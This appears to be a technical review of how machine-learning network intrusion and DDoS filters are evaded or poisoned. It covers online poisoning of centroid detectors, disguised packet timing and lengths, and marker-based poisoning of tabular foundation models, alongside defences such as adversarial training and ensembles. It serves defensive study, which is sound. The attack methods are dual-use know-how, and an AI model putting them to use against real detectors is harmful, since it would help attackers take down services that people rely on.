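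Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, calculated how penalizing attackers for altering their messages affects the detection rate. Their detector uses a classic statistical test that catches as many attacks as possible for a fixed rate of false alarms. Like the filter of Li and colleagues, it rejects messages with a high ratio of attack probability to normal probability. The attacker's penalty is scaled by a number λ and grows with the difference between the messages they send and those they would send without a detector.

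If the detector doesn't anticipate any disguise, the attacker's best response is to send fewer of the messages that it would reject, reducing them by a factor of e^(−1/λ) relative to the rest. A test that would have caught a share p of undisguised attacks then catches

p × e^(−1/λ) / (p × e^(−1/λ) + 1 − p).

A test that catches 90% of undisguised attacks would catch 77% of disguised ones when λ is 1, 55% when λ is 0.5, and 6% when λ is 0.2. It would catch none if disguise had no drawback for the attacker.

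In that last case, the attacker's best response is to send the original attack traffic with every rejected message removed. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector, but someone who knows nothing about it could produce exactly the same mix of traffic by discarding whatever it rejects, as long as its verdicts stay fixed and the attacker gets reliable feedback on them.

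They also studied a detector designed to account for disguise. It outperforms one that isn't, though it still does worse than a detector that faces no disguise. It rejects a message only if the probability that a normal user sent it is below a set limit. If the attacker loses nothing by disguising messages, and normal users send at least that share of all messages, the attacker can disguise the attack so that the detector rejects nothing. For example, if attack messages arrive at ten times the rate of normal ones, about 9% of all messages are legitimate. If the attack traffic looks exactly like normal traffic, every message has a 9% chance of being legitimate, so a detector with a limit of 5% would admit them all.

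These results are mathematical, and λ is hard to measure on a real network, but they suggest that filters should rely on properties that are hard to change. An attacker can easily alter a packet's length. Forging a customer's address can be easy too, but receiving the replies sent to that address is much harder.

### Measuring detection on selected traffic

Researchers still mostly measure detection rates on attacks not adapted to the detector, as *BARS* does. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tests two methods for spotting traffic altered to fool a detector, but assumes the attacker doesn't know these methods are in use. It acknowledges that an attacker who optimised against them could make them less effective, and leaves that test to future work.

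Performative risk, a measure from machine-learning theory, is more suitable. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes it as a model's expected error on the data that its deployment brings about. The measure belongs to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later receive. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts attacks on classifiers as a case of performative prediction because the deployed model determines which inputs an attacker will send. The fixed-verdict filter at the start of this section has an ordinary false-accept rate of 10%, but its rate is 100% on the traffic that an attacker with feedback would go on to send.

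Retraining the filter on this new traffic doesn't necessarily minimise performative risk. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a model that no longer changes when trained on the data it produces, but *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* points out that a different model may have a lower performative risk. A filter could therefore stop changing even though attackers adapting to a different filter would get less of their traffic through.

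## Filters that keep learning during an attack

A filter can block an attack more accurately if it learns during the attack, but without labels it has to learn from whatever traffic arrives. If four fifths of the requests are malicious, the attacker supplies four fifths of the training data just by sending the flood.

The filter collects traffic for, say, a minute, updates its model, and applies the new model to the next minute's traffic, so the model is always slightly out of date. This lag does little harm while the attack stays the same. But in 2005 simulations by Li and colleagues, when attackers kept changing their traffic, filters with short learning windows did worse than a filter that didn't learn at all.

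### Shifting traffic against two deep-learning filters

Tann and Chang tested whether neural networks have the same weakness. They attacked the two filters that Tann and colleagues had published the year before: the ratio filter, which ranks requests by P_n/P_d, and the classifier. Tann and Chang set both to update every minute and to drop 80% of requests. For comparison, they ran the ratio filter's model of normal traffic by itself. The attacker couldn't poison that model because it didn't learn during the attack.

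Tann and Chang based their tests on the HULK, LOIC and CAIDA floods from the earlier study, and generated the attack traffic with a model that imitates observed traffic. During each test, the traffic switched at random among three preset mixes. The attacker had a copy of the target's normal traffic to imitate in one version of the tests, and only traffic from an attack in the other.

This attacker doesn't need feedback or any knowledge of the filter's features, but Tann and Chang say the attack depends on a reasonable estimate of how often the filter updates. The attack doesn't involve forged identities. Their example of a request is a whole visit to a website, which requires an address that can receive replies, so in practice the attacker would probably use hijacked machines. The experiment tests what happens when the behaviour of the traffic keeps changing, whatever its source.

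On HULK, Tann and Chang report that false rejects rose from 10.3% to 63.0% for the ratio filter and from 3.8% to 56.8% for the classifier. They call the higher rates worse than a random guess.

However, the "before" figures come from tests in which the filters dropped half of all requests, not 80%. Attacks made up 61% of the original HULK test. A filter that dropped 80% of those requests would have rejected at least 49% of the legitimate ones, even with a perfect ranking. Comparing the two sets of figures therefore can't show how much damage the shifting traffic did. A filter that drops 80% of requests at random also rejects 80% of legitimate requests, so rejecting 60% is better than random.

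### Checking the error rates

Comparing filters on the same shifting traffic is fairer, but the published error rates need checking first. Recall is the share of positive cases that a filter catches, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses, so the two should add to 100%. For the normal-only filter on HULK, Tann and Chang report a recall of 95.6% and a false-negative rate of 78.2%, which add to 173.8%.

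The other measures imply that "positive" means malicious, so the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests dropped. On HULK, the ratio filter dropped 80% of requests, and 81.9% of those were malicious, so blocked attacks made up 65.5% of all requests. If its recall of 85.1% refers to attacks, then attacks made up 77% of the test and legitimate requests 23%. The filter also dropped legitimate requests amounting to 14.5% of the total, which is 63% of the legitimate ones and matches the published false-positive rate. The same check works for the normal-only filter on HULK and for both filters on LOIC.

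Only the false-negative rates don't fit, possibly because they come from a different threshold. A perfect filter that dropped 20% of these requests instead of 80% would still let through about three quarters of the attack, close to several of the published values. Whatever the reason, the claim that false-negative rates sometimes reached nearly 100% is unreliable.

The CAIDA results contain another error. For some filters, the number given as the false-positive rate is really the share of dropped requests that were legitimate. The correct rate follows from the precision and recall. With that correction, these are the shares of legitimate requests rejected when the attacker imitated normal traffic and the filter dropped 80% of requests:

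| Filter | HULK | LOIC | CAIDA 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal traffic only | 28% | 24% | 1% |
| Ratio filter, updated every minute | 63% | 65% | 80% |
| Ratio filter, trained on all the attack data | 83% | 97% | 79% |
| Random dropping | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Learning during the attack made filtering worse. It more than doubled false rejects on HULK and LOIC, and on CAIDA it made a nearly perfect filter no better than random dropping. False accepts, calculated from recall, also rose from 4% to 15% on HULK and from 2% to 20% on CAIDA.

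The results for the classifier are less certain. Its other scores on HULK imply that it rejected about 43% of legitimate requests, not the published 57%. Either figure is well above the normal-only filter's 28%. Its scores on LOIC are too inconsistent to support any conclusion.

Giving the attacker access to the target's normal traffic made little difference to the attack on HULK, but on CAIDA it increased the share of legitimate requests that the attack caused the ratio filter to reject from about 14% to 80%.

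### Why learning made the filter worse

Tann and Chang argue that the filters adapt too quickly to the latest traffic, so the attacker stays ahead of them. This can only be part of the explanation, because the version of the ratio filter that trained on all the attack data at once did even worse on HULK and LOIC, although it didn't have to adapt to new traffic. Tann and Chang take this as a sign that the networks have difficulty learning several kinds of attack traffic together.

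They also say the generated traffic was so similar to normal traffic that the ratio filter scored both the same. But the normal-only filter separated them quite well, so the two can't have been that similar. The problem must lie at least partly in the model that learns during the attack.

The generated traffic seems to have been easier to recognise than the original floods. The normal-only filter did worse than chance on the original LOIC attack, but much better than chance on the generated version, where it dropped 24% of legitimate requests while dropping 80% of all traffic. Tann and Chang acknowledge that the generated traffic only needed to confuse the filters, not to be very realistic. The normal-only filter's good results may therefore be weak evidence of how it would cope with a real attacker who imitates customers well.

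### Changing the update interval

The attack depends on guessing when the filter updates, so Tann and Chang tried making the updates unpredictable. The filter learned from the first five minutes of the attack, then updated at random intervals of one to three minutes. They report that this greatly reduced the attack's effect on the classifier. The table gives the classifier's published accuracy and false rejects before and after the change.

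| Attack | What the attacker imitated | Accuracy | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HULK | Normal traffic | 84% → 68% | 57% → 45% |
| LOIC | Normal traffic | 21% → 37% | 20% → 76% |
| CAIDA 2007 | Normal traffic | 88% → 94% | 11% → 3% |
| HULK | Attack traffic | 65% → 49% | 68% → 47% |
| LOIC | Attack traffic | 83% → 53% | 84% → 57% |
| CAIDA 2007 | Attack traffic | 80% → 33% | 100% → 100% |

Both measures improved in only one of the six tests. In three others, false rejects fell but so did accuracy, because the classifier let in more of the attack. On HULK with imitated normal traffic, for example, the share of attack requests it caught fell from 93% to 67%. Judging from its scores, the share of all requests it dropped fell from 81% to 58%. A filter that drops less traffic will usually reject fewer customers, even if it is no better at telling them from attackers.

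The ratio filter's false rejects rose from 63% to 68% on HULK and from 65% to 81% on LOIC when the attacker imitated normal traffic. On CAIDA, its false rejects can't have changed, because its accuracy, precision and recall were the same with and without the imitation. The published figure falls from 80% to 19%, but the 19% is again the share of dropped requests that were legitimate.

These results are weak evidence for unpredictable updates, though such updates may still be a good idea. Tann and Chang also suggest training the filter beforehand on many kinds of shifting attack traffic or, during an attack, admitting only requests that look very close to normal. They leave both for future work.

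### How far an attacker can move the normal model

The ratio filter kept its model of normal traffic fixed during the attack, but many anomaly detectors update theirs continually to keep up with changes in legitimate traffic. An attacker can then try to train the detector to treat attack traffic as normal. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out how far an attacker can mislead one simple kind of detector this way.

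The detector represents each request as a point and takes the average of n training points as its centre, c. It accepts a new point x if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r,

where r is a fixed radius, and flags anything further away. Accepted points join the training data and move the centre. The attacker wants to move it far enough that a particular attack falls within the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the model exactly at all times, so their results describe the worst case.

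The detector adds a point to its training data only if the point lies within r of the current centre, so each added point moves the centre by at most about r/n. How quickly these moves add up depends on what the detector does with old data. Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, and let i be the number of attack points.

If the detector never discards anything, each new point counts for less than the one before, and

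D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

If it keeps only n points' worth of data, then in the worst case

D = i/n.

The attacker needs at least 19n points to move the centre by three radii in the first case, but only 3n in the second. Unlimited memory is therefore much safer, but it also stops the detector from adjusting to real changes in traffic, which was the reason for updating it. Discarding random points gives the same result on average as the second formula. When the detector discarded whichever old point was closest to the new one, the attacker's progress in simulations was still proportional to the number of points sent.

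Kloft and Laskov also tested the last of these rules on real web requests, with 250 training points and 20 types of attack. The attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the original number of training points to get an attack accepted.

### Limiting the attacker's share

These results assume that all the new training data comes from the attacker. The position changes completely if legitimate requests keep arriving too. Suppose a share ν of the new points comes from the attacker. Each of those points pushes the centre outward by 1/n of a radius. Legitimate points are on average at the original centre, so each pulls it back by D/n. The centre stops moving when the two effects balance:

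ν × 1/n = (1 − ν) × D/n, so D = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 10% of the training data can't move the centre more than 0.11 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov calculated the share of the data an attacker would need for each of the 20 attack types and got values between 5.5% and 15.2%. In a simulation of one attack with a calculated share of 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

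This limit is reassuring for a busy website in ordinary times, because supplying 15% of its traffic would be expensive and conspicuous. It does not protect a filter that learns from all arriving traffic during a flood. If the attacker supplies 80% of the training data, the formula allows a shift of four radii, far more than the attacks that Kloft and Laskov studied would need, since those lay less than 0.2 radii outside the boundary.

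The formula also assumes that the detector accepts all legitimate requests. Once the centre has moved far enough, the detector starts rejecting some of them, and the rejected requests no longer pull the centre back. As a safeguard, Kloft and Laskov make the detector return to an earlier, safe model and stop learning for a while if false rejects exceed a set limit. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% was high enough to avoid constant interruptions.

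The safeguard needs a reliable estimate of false rejects. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period, such as 24 hours, before the detector learns from it, but a filter can't wait that long during a flood. It could test each updated model on normal traffic recorded before the attack. This test would have exposed the damage to the ratio filter if the recorded traffic still resembled that of current customers. But an attacker can still stop the filter from adapting by triggering the safeguard.

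These formulas apply only to detectors that use distance from an average. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many poisoned samples an attacker would need to defeat three other common methods, and checks the estimates on standard test datasets. The estimates could help an operator decide whether a detector is safe to update automatically.

### Training that tolerates bad data

Another approach is to let some bad data in but reduce its influence. Suppose five readings of traffic on a link are 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11. If an attacker raises the last one to 100, the mean jumps from 10 to 27.8, but the median stays at 10.

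A defence called Antidote applies this idea to a detector that watches traffic volumes across a large network. The original detector learns which variations in volume are normal, so an attacker can add irregular bursts of traffic along one route until a later flood there no longer stands out. Antidote uses a measure of variation that extreme values affect much less. Its designers found that poisoning did far less damage to it than to the original detector, and that it performed almost as well as the original when nobody was poisoning the data.

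The median, however, resists bad data only while most of the data is good. An attacker who supplies four of the five readings can set the median to any value. Methods of this kind therefore suit a detector that learns between attacks much better than one that learns during a flood.

Other defences try to remove suspicious examples before the model learns from them. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) tested four defences for models that update after every new example and found them highly effective when the classification task was easy. It also notes that such defences remove some clean examples. A flood is easy to separate from customers' requests when the two look very different, but hard when the attacker imitates customers.

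### Slow or fast learning

Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could poison several of their filters for B-root during learning. They suggest learning over longer periods and from random samples of traffic. This fits the theory, since a larger n means the attacker needs more points to move the centre. But a larger n only slows the attacker down, because in Kloft and Laskov's calculations a permanent limit came from the attacker's share of the data, regardless of n.

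A patient attacker can also exploit periodic retraining. If the operator retrains a detector every week, the attacker can increase the amount of unusual traffic slightly each week, so that no single change looks suspicious.

A filter should probably learn normal traffic and attack traffic at different speeds. Normal traffic changes slowly, and an attacker usually supplies only a small part of it between floods, so the filter can learn it over weeks and stop when an attack begins. The filter has to learn what the attack looks like quickly, while the description is still useful, and from data that the attacker largely controls.

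The fast part reduced false rejects against the original HULK flood but increased them against the shifting version. An operator can't tell in advance which kind of attack is coming, so relying on the fast part would be risky without a way to detect when it is doing harm and switch back to the model of normal traffic.

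## Disguising the traffic instead of the source

An attacker who sends from hijacked machines can't make those machines' addresses look familiar to a filter, but can still change the length, number and timing of the packets. Many learned detectors classify traffic by such properties without using the source address.

Researchers have studied disguised traffic far more than forged identities, but mostly by altering records of traffic instead of packets.

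### Altered records and altered packets

A feature-space attack changes the numbers a detector has computed from the traffic, while a traffic-space attack changes the packets themselves. Feature-space attacks are easy in a laboratory, but on a real network the attacker would need access to the data after the detector had collected it. Zou, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Analysis of Neural Network Detectors for Network Attacks* that attackers can normally act only before they send their packets.

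The features also depend on one another. Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes and lasts two seconds. Its mean packet length is 500 bytes, and it carries 2,500 bytes a second. A feature-space attack could raise the mean length to 600 bytes without changing the other numbers, but no set of packets would produce that record. An attacker who lengthened the actual packets would also raise the total to 6,000 bytes and the rate to 3,000 bytes a second, and the higher rate might look more suspicious. Attackers have even less control over features computed from the replies, because another machine sends those replies.

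The packets must also follow the rules of their protocol. Zou and colleagues tested this with a neural network that detects ARP poisoning, in which an attacker on a local network gives false information about which device holds an address. They tried 17 general-purpose methods for fooling neural networks, nine of which produced more than 500 altered samples in total. They converted the samples into real packets and sent them to a target machine, but none of the attacks worked. They examined the output of one method and found that most of the packets no longer counted as ARP packets, because the method had changed the field that identifies the packet's type.

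Zou and colleagues call this an elementary mistake that no sensible attacker would make. Their result is therefore strong evidence against methods that ignore the protocol, but we can learn little from it about attackers who follow the protocol.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (2019) defines four conditions for a realisable attack in fields such as software, where an attacker can't simply turn altered feature values back into a working object. The same conditions apply to traffic.

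| Condition | Requirement | Example for network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make the change | A client can lengthen its own packets but not the server's replies |
| Preserved semantics | Automated tests confirm that the altered object still does its job | A flood still exhausts the server |
| Plausibility | A human analyst would believe that the object is genuine | A web request looks like one a browser could send |
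| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives automated processing outside the model | Ordinary network delays don't undo a change in timing |

In the journal version, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace the last condition with "absent artifacts", which emphasizes the traces an alteration might leave.

### Finding a disguise without seeing the model

Attackers who can't inspect a detector have two general ways to look for a disguise that fools it. One is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, finds changes to the traffic that fool it, and hopes the same changes fool the real detector. This can work because models trained on similar data often separate normal from malicious traffic in similar ways. The attacker needs data resembling the target's and a good guess at its features, but doesn't need to see how the target classifies any traffic.

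Some researchers instead train the substitute to imitate the target's outputs, so the attacker again needs feedback from the target. Nassiri et al. used the probability that the target assigned to each class, but a filter that only drops or admits traffic doesn't reveal those probabilities.

The other approach is query-based search, in which the attacker submits variations of the traffic to the real detector and keeps the changes that help evade it. This requires no substitute model, but the attacker needs feedback, such as blocked connections or the indirect signs used in "silent probing". A defender may also notice the repeated queries.

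A substitute model, like a private copy of the detector, is of little use against a filter that judges traffic by source, because it lacks the filter's record of regular visitors.

### Altered floods against a real feature extractor

*GADoT* (Abdelaty, Scott-Hayward and colleagues, 2022) tested altered packets without using a substitute model or querying the detector. The attacker knows only what published research reveals about which features detectors commonly use. The target was LUCID, a neural network that classifies a flow from 11 properties of up to ten packets within a ten-second window. The source address is not one of these properties.

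Researchers altered packets in traces of connection-request floods and web-request floods, then passed them through LUCID's normal feature extractor. LUCID missed less than 0.1% of the malicious flows before the alterations and up to 61.5% afterwards.

GADoT protects the detector through adversarial training, which means adding altered attacks to the training data with the correct label. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One generates fake benign flows, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. GADoT then copies feature values from the fake flows into attack records, so the detector learns to recognise attacks that resemble normal traffic in some respect.

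The table shows the share of altered malicious flows that LUCID missed. The last column is for a simpler form of adversarial training, which uses the model's gradients to make small changes in the directions that increase its error fastest.

| Alteration | No defence | GADoT | Gradient-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing, web flood | 61.5% | 1.8% | 31.2% |
| Packet splitting, web flood | 10.2% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
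| A header flag, connection flood | 50.7% | 0.0% | 50.7% |
| Extra packets, connection flood | 34.9% | 0.0% | 14.9% |
| Three changes together, connection flood | 58.4% | 0.0% | 56.6% |

GADoT altered one feature at a time during training, but the detector also handled three changes at once. This is encouraging, although the training had covered every feature that the tests changed.

The header-flag result suggests that the original detector relied on a shortcut. The flag does not affect whether the flood works. Abdelaty and colleagues set it at random, which would give about half of the packets a new value, and the detector missed about half of the flows. We would expect this if the detector had learned to treat one value of the flag as a nearly certain sign of an attack. In this case, adversarial training may have worked mainly by reducing a reliance on the flag that the training data had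 encouraged.

With the protection in place, the share of alarms that were correct on unaltered connection floods fell from 99.85% to 97.4%. If the test set had equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, as the training set did, the false-reject rate rose from about 0.15% to 2.7%. At the small site in Axelsson's example, with 100,000 events a day, that would mean about 2,700 false alarms a day instead of 150.

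The experiment also measured how often the attack was detected, but not how much damage it did. A machine that waits between packets sends fewer requests in the same time, so the attacker may need more machines to exhaust the server. Abdelaty and colleagues mention the option of adding machines, but their error rates don't account for the extra machines needed.

Changing packet timing helps attackers disguise only some kinds of traffic. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) found that shifting packet times in industrial networks reduced detection of flows with enough packets but hardly affected detection of flows with fewer.

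Han and colleagues also altered traffic in a 2021 study, but their defence was less successful. Their attack achieved more than 97% evasion, and their proposed defence reduced this only to 50%, according to *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026). The targets included Kitsune, an anomaly detector, whereas LUCID learns from labelled attacks.

### Why the choice of training changes matters

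We can write adversarial training as a min-max problem. Let x be a traffic record, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and L the model's error on a record. Let S be the set of changes that the defender expects an attacker to make. The defender then looks for the parameters that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part finds the change δ that causes the largest error. The outer part adjusts the model to minimize the average of that worst error over the training data. In practice, programs only approximate the inner part by searching for a change that causes a large error. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* uses a common search method that takes repeated steps in the direction that increases the error.

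This formula does not reward the model for resisting changes outside S. Suppose a detector adds up points for suspicious packet lengths and timing, and flags any flow with four points or more. A typical attack scores three points for each. The table shows how the attack's total might change after the detector is trained against disguised lengths alone.

| Detector | No disguise | Length disguised | Timing disguised |
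|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained against disguised lengths | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The ordinary detector misses attacks that disguise either length or timing. Training fixes the length problem by making the detector rely mostly on timing, but it still misses attacks with disguised timing. To resist both disguises, it would have to find other evidence or flag flows on weaker evidence, which would probably cause more false rejects.

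Gradient-based training may have helped LUCID so little because it prepared the model for small changes, while the disguised floods had large changes in a few features. Abdelaty and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a model which helps generate its own training attacks can learn to generate weak ones.

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, tested a mismatch of this kind more directly. They trained a group of six models against gradient-based changes, then tested it on records with random noise added to each feature and on records with every feature shifted by a fixed amount. Adversarial training didn't help with either. With it, accuracy went from 54.5% to 53.4% on the noisy records and from 49.1% to 48.9% on the shifted ones.

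However, the training didn't help much with gradient-based changes either. Average accuracy on those fell from 92.5% to 92.0%, and accuracy on the type used in training rose only from 95.9% to 96.5%, though the models had little room to improve there. The results are therefore consistent with the theory, but they are weaker evidence than a test in which training clearly worked against one kind of change and failed against another.

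### Comparing types of model

Operators could avoid part of the problem by choosing a type of model that is naturally harder to fool, if one exists. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* compared two neural networks and a random forest on about 1.2 million labelled flows from a network of smart devices. The study used each neural network's own gradients to alter the flows used to test that network. A random forest has no gradients, so the study tested it on flows altered to fool one of the neural networks.

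| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, smallest change | Accuracy, largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 99.1% | 95.5% | 28.7% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 99.4% | 85.0% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 28.0% |

The smallest change was a single step of one hundredth of a feature's standard deviation. The largest was one tenth of a standard deviation and was made with the stronger, repeated search.

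The most accurate model was the easiest to fool, even though the changes were designed for another model. Its score of 26.8% is about what it would have got by labelling every flow benign, since benign flows made up 26.9% of the test set. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* attributes the sharp drop to the series of thresholds in each decision tree, where a tiny change can send a record down a different branch.

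The choice of features may also be responsible, since they included the time of recording and an identifier for each flow. In Roy and Minu's data, timestamps revealed the attacks because each type had its own time slot. If the forest had learned a similar pattern, a small shift in the recorded time could be enough to make it misclassify a flow, though an attacker could only cause that shift by attacking at a different time, not by altering the detector's records.

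The study recommends the six-layer network for real deployments, but the evidence for that seems weak, since all three models scored below 30% at the largest change. The study also acknowledges that its altered records would correspond to broken packets.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reports a broader comparison of 15 models trained on flow records covering 20 kinds of attack. Alatawi used eight methods to alter malicious records until they fooled one of the models, a neural network, then tested whether the same altered records also fooled the other 14. All the changes were again in feature space.

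On average, the models missed 56% of the altered records according to the results section, but 41% according to the abstract. The other published figures support the higher number. The models caught 87% of unaltered attacks and 67% of a test set that combined 230,879 unaltered attacks with 205,224 altered ones, so they must have missed about 55% of the altered records.

By the same rough calculation, the random forest missed about 70% of the altered records, LightGBM about 25%, and a small neural network about a third. The network that the changes were designed to fool missed about 80%.

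The random forest therefore did badly in both studies, but thresholds can't fully explain this. LightGBM also consists of decision trees, and it resisted the altered records better than any of the other 14 models, so a recommendation based on the broad type of model could easily be wrong.

Success rates varied as much between attack methods as between models. The three methods that transferred best had median success rates between 82% and 88%, two others averaged about 50%, and the remaining three did worse. A detector tested against only one of the weaker methods could look much safer than it is.

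### Combining several models

A disguise that fools one model may not fool another, so a defender might combine several models and take a majority vote. This helps only if most of them recognise the altered traffic. If nine models make their mistakes independently and each misses 30% of altered records, a majority vote misses about 10%. When each model misses 85%, the vote misses more than 99%.

Alatawi's results follow this pattern. Ensembles of nine of the models most accurate on ordinary traffic missed 98% and 95% of the records altered by two of the methods that transferred well, but only 13% and 9% of those altered by two methods that transferred poorly. Across all eight methods, the ensembles missed 52% to 60% of the altered records, depending on how they combined the models. They did no better than the average single model and much worse than LightGBM alone.

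Adversarial training reduced the average miss rate to 25%, but the rate still varied widely between attack methods. The trained models missed 5% or less of the records altered by two gradient-based methods, but 44% and 39% of those altered by two others. An ensemble of adversarially trained LightGBM models did best, missing 3% on average. It detected every altered record from seven of the methods and missed 27% from the eighth.

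That 3% probably overstates the protection, because the training data came from the same eight methods, applied to the same neural network. Alatawi also trained a classifier that correctly identified which method had altered a record 97% of the time, so the methods evidently leave recognisable traces. The ensemble may have learned to spot those traces rather than the underlying attacks, in which case a new method could still fool it. Alatawi says the results are not a general guarantee and leaves unseen methods to future work.

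Olukola and Rahimi use disagreement between models as a warning sign. Their system, AMDS, combines this disagreement with the models' uncertainty and the traffic's distance from normal, then gives more weight to the models that did best against the suspected kind of change. Compared with a plain vote of the same models, it raised average accuracy on altered traffic from 80.9% to 84.8% on their main dataset. Most of the gain came from records with random noise, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8%. Accuracy on unaltered traffic fell by two points. On another dataset, AMDS made no real difference, with 52.7% accuracy against 52.9% for the plain vote.

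Olukola and Rahimi also tested attacks designed with full knowledge of AMDS, a kind of test few of the other studies attempted. Only 4.2% succeeded, but this is probably better evidence of weak attacks than of a strong defence. The plain vote was slightly more accurate than AMDS against the same altered records, at 95.8% to 94.4%. The part of AMDS that looks for tampering flagged only 3.1% of those records, even though its threshold was set to flag about 10% of unaltered traffic.

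Soltani and colleagues put two defences in sequence. A group of seven models classifies the traffic first, and any traffic it labels benign then goes to an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal traffic and reconstructs unusual traffic poorly. The researchers kept the features that an attacker presumably couldn't change fixed, which partly meets the first condition for a realisable attack, but they didn't send any traffic.

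On NSL-KDD, a dataset from 2009, the seven models alone detected 72.4% of attacks. Adding the autoencoder raised this to 77.8%, adding adversarial training instead raised it to 90.3%, and adding both raised it to 93.0%. On a newer dataset, adversarial training raised detection from 86.1% to 99.8%, which left almost no room for improvement from the autoencoder.

These detection rates don't count normal traffic that the system wrongly rejects. Soltani and colleagues set the autoencoder to flag anything it reconstructed worse than 95% of their validation data. If those data were benign, it will wrongly flag about 5% of normal traffic, in addition to any that the seven models reject. On unaltered traffic from the newer dataset, the full system had an F1 score of 73.6%, while a simple method that compares each record with its nearest neighbours scored 81.5%.

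### Models that learn from examples on the spot

A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many tables. The operator gives it labelled examples, and it classifies new rows by comparing them with those examples, without further training. This could suit network detection because the operator can update the detector by replacing the examples.

Nassiri et al. tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, along with XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees. They gave each model 2,000 labelled flows to learn from and 1,000 to classify, and repeated every test five times. They made the changes using substitute models that agreed with the target models on 98% to 99% of unaltered flows.

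They also applied random changes of the same maximum size, to separate the effect of a well-chosen disguise from a general sensitivity to noise. On CIC-IDS2017, the chosen changes altered up to 38 percentage points more verdicts than random ones for TabPFN-2.5, and up to 39 points more for XGBoost. For TabICL, the advantage was 35 points at the smallest change but less than one point at the largest. At that size, the chosen changes would have looked like a highly effective attack without the control, but random noise did almost as much damage.

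On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from smart devices, the largest advantages were between 51 and 54 points for all three models. The foundation models were therefore not clearly more or less vulnerable than the conventional one.

Nassiri et al. claim only a weakness in the models, because the changes could alter every feature independently and didn't have to follow any protocol. They add that the largest changes may be unrealistic for some features.

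The examples are another weakness, specific to foundation models. On CIC-IDS2017, Nassiri et al. put a marker in 10 of the 2,000 examples and labelled them benign. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 96% of attacks with the same marker as benign, and TabICL classified 99.7% as benign, while both remained accurate on ordinary traffic. This attack requires tampering with the operator's labelled data. An attacker who could only influence which genuine, correctly labelled flows served as examples did no measurable harm, even when choosing a fifth of them, but Nassiri et al. tested only one way of choosing.

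## What has been seen in real networks

Laboratory tests can show that an attack is possible, but not whether anyone carries it out. Records of real attacks can fail to distinguish four behaviours: forging source addresses in a flood, rotating through real addresses, changing tactics after a block, and deliberately testing a learned model. An attacker can do the first three without knowing that a learned model exists, so they don't show that the attacker was testing one.

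Nobody can watch all of the internet's traffic, and each way of collecting evidence captures only part of an attack.

| Source of evidence | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope, a large block of unused addresses | Replies that victims send to randomly forged addresses | Floods from real addresses, and forgeries that copy regular visitors |
| Decoy server that looks useful for reflection | Requests forged in a victim's name | Floods that don't use the decoy |
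| Flow records from a provider or protection company | Traffic on its way to a target | Attacks on other networks, and often whether a source is genuine |
| Seizure of a criminal service | The service's equipment and customers | How the target's filter treated the traffic |

Companies that sell protection against flood attacks hold much of the best data, but they profit when the threat looks large. Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024), in *The Age of DDoScovery*, examined 24 reports from 22 of these companies and concluded that the reports mainly serve to promote the companies' products and that some companies pick figures to make attacks look worse. Even the most detailed reports don't clearly explain how the company identified an attack.

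### Forged addresses in floods

In *Analyzing Large DDoS Attacks Using Multiple Data Sources*, an early direct measurement, Mao, Sekar and colleagues estimated that fewer than 1% of the large attacks crossing one major provider's network during four weeks in March 2006 used randomly forged source addresses. They based this on two tests. First, they took attacks from the provider's flow records, which captured floods regardless of source address, and checked whether a telescope covering 1/256 of the IPv4 address space had received replies from the same victims. They found only four matches. Second, they looked for private addresses, which random forgery would produce but genuine senders on the public internet wouldn't use.

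About 70% of those floods each came from fewer than 50 separately run networks. Two networks supplied 72% of all the attack traffic in the four weeks. The traffic was much less concentrated in an 11-month sample, where the 18 largest contributors supplied 32%.

Attackers still forge source addresses at random. Hiesgen and colleagues compared ten datasets from 2019 to mid-2023. Two telescopes and two groups of decoys recorded 28.5 million targets, counting an address once for each day an attack on it began. The telescopes recorded 32% of these, or about 9 million targets of randomly forged floods, roughly 5,600 a day.

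The contrast with 2006 may be mostly due to the size of the attacks counted. Mao and colleagues counted only attacks of at least 10 million packets, whereas the larger telescope in the later study could detect a flood of 0.026 megabits per second, too weak to disrupt most servers. Most of the forged attacks the 2006 telescope recorded were also small.

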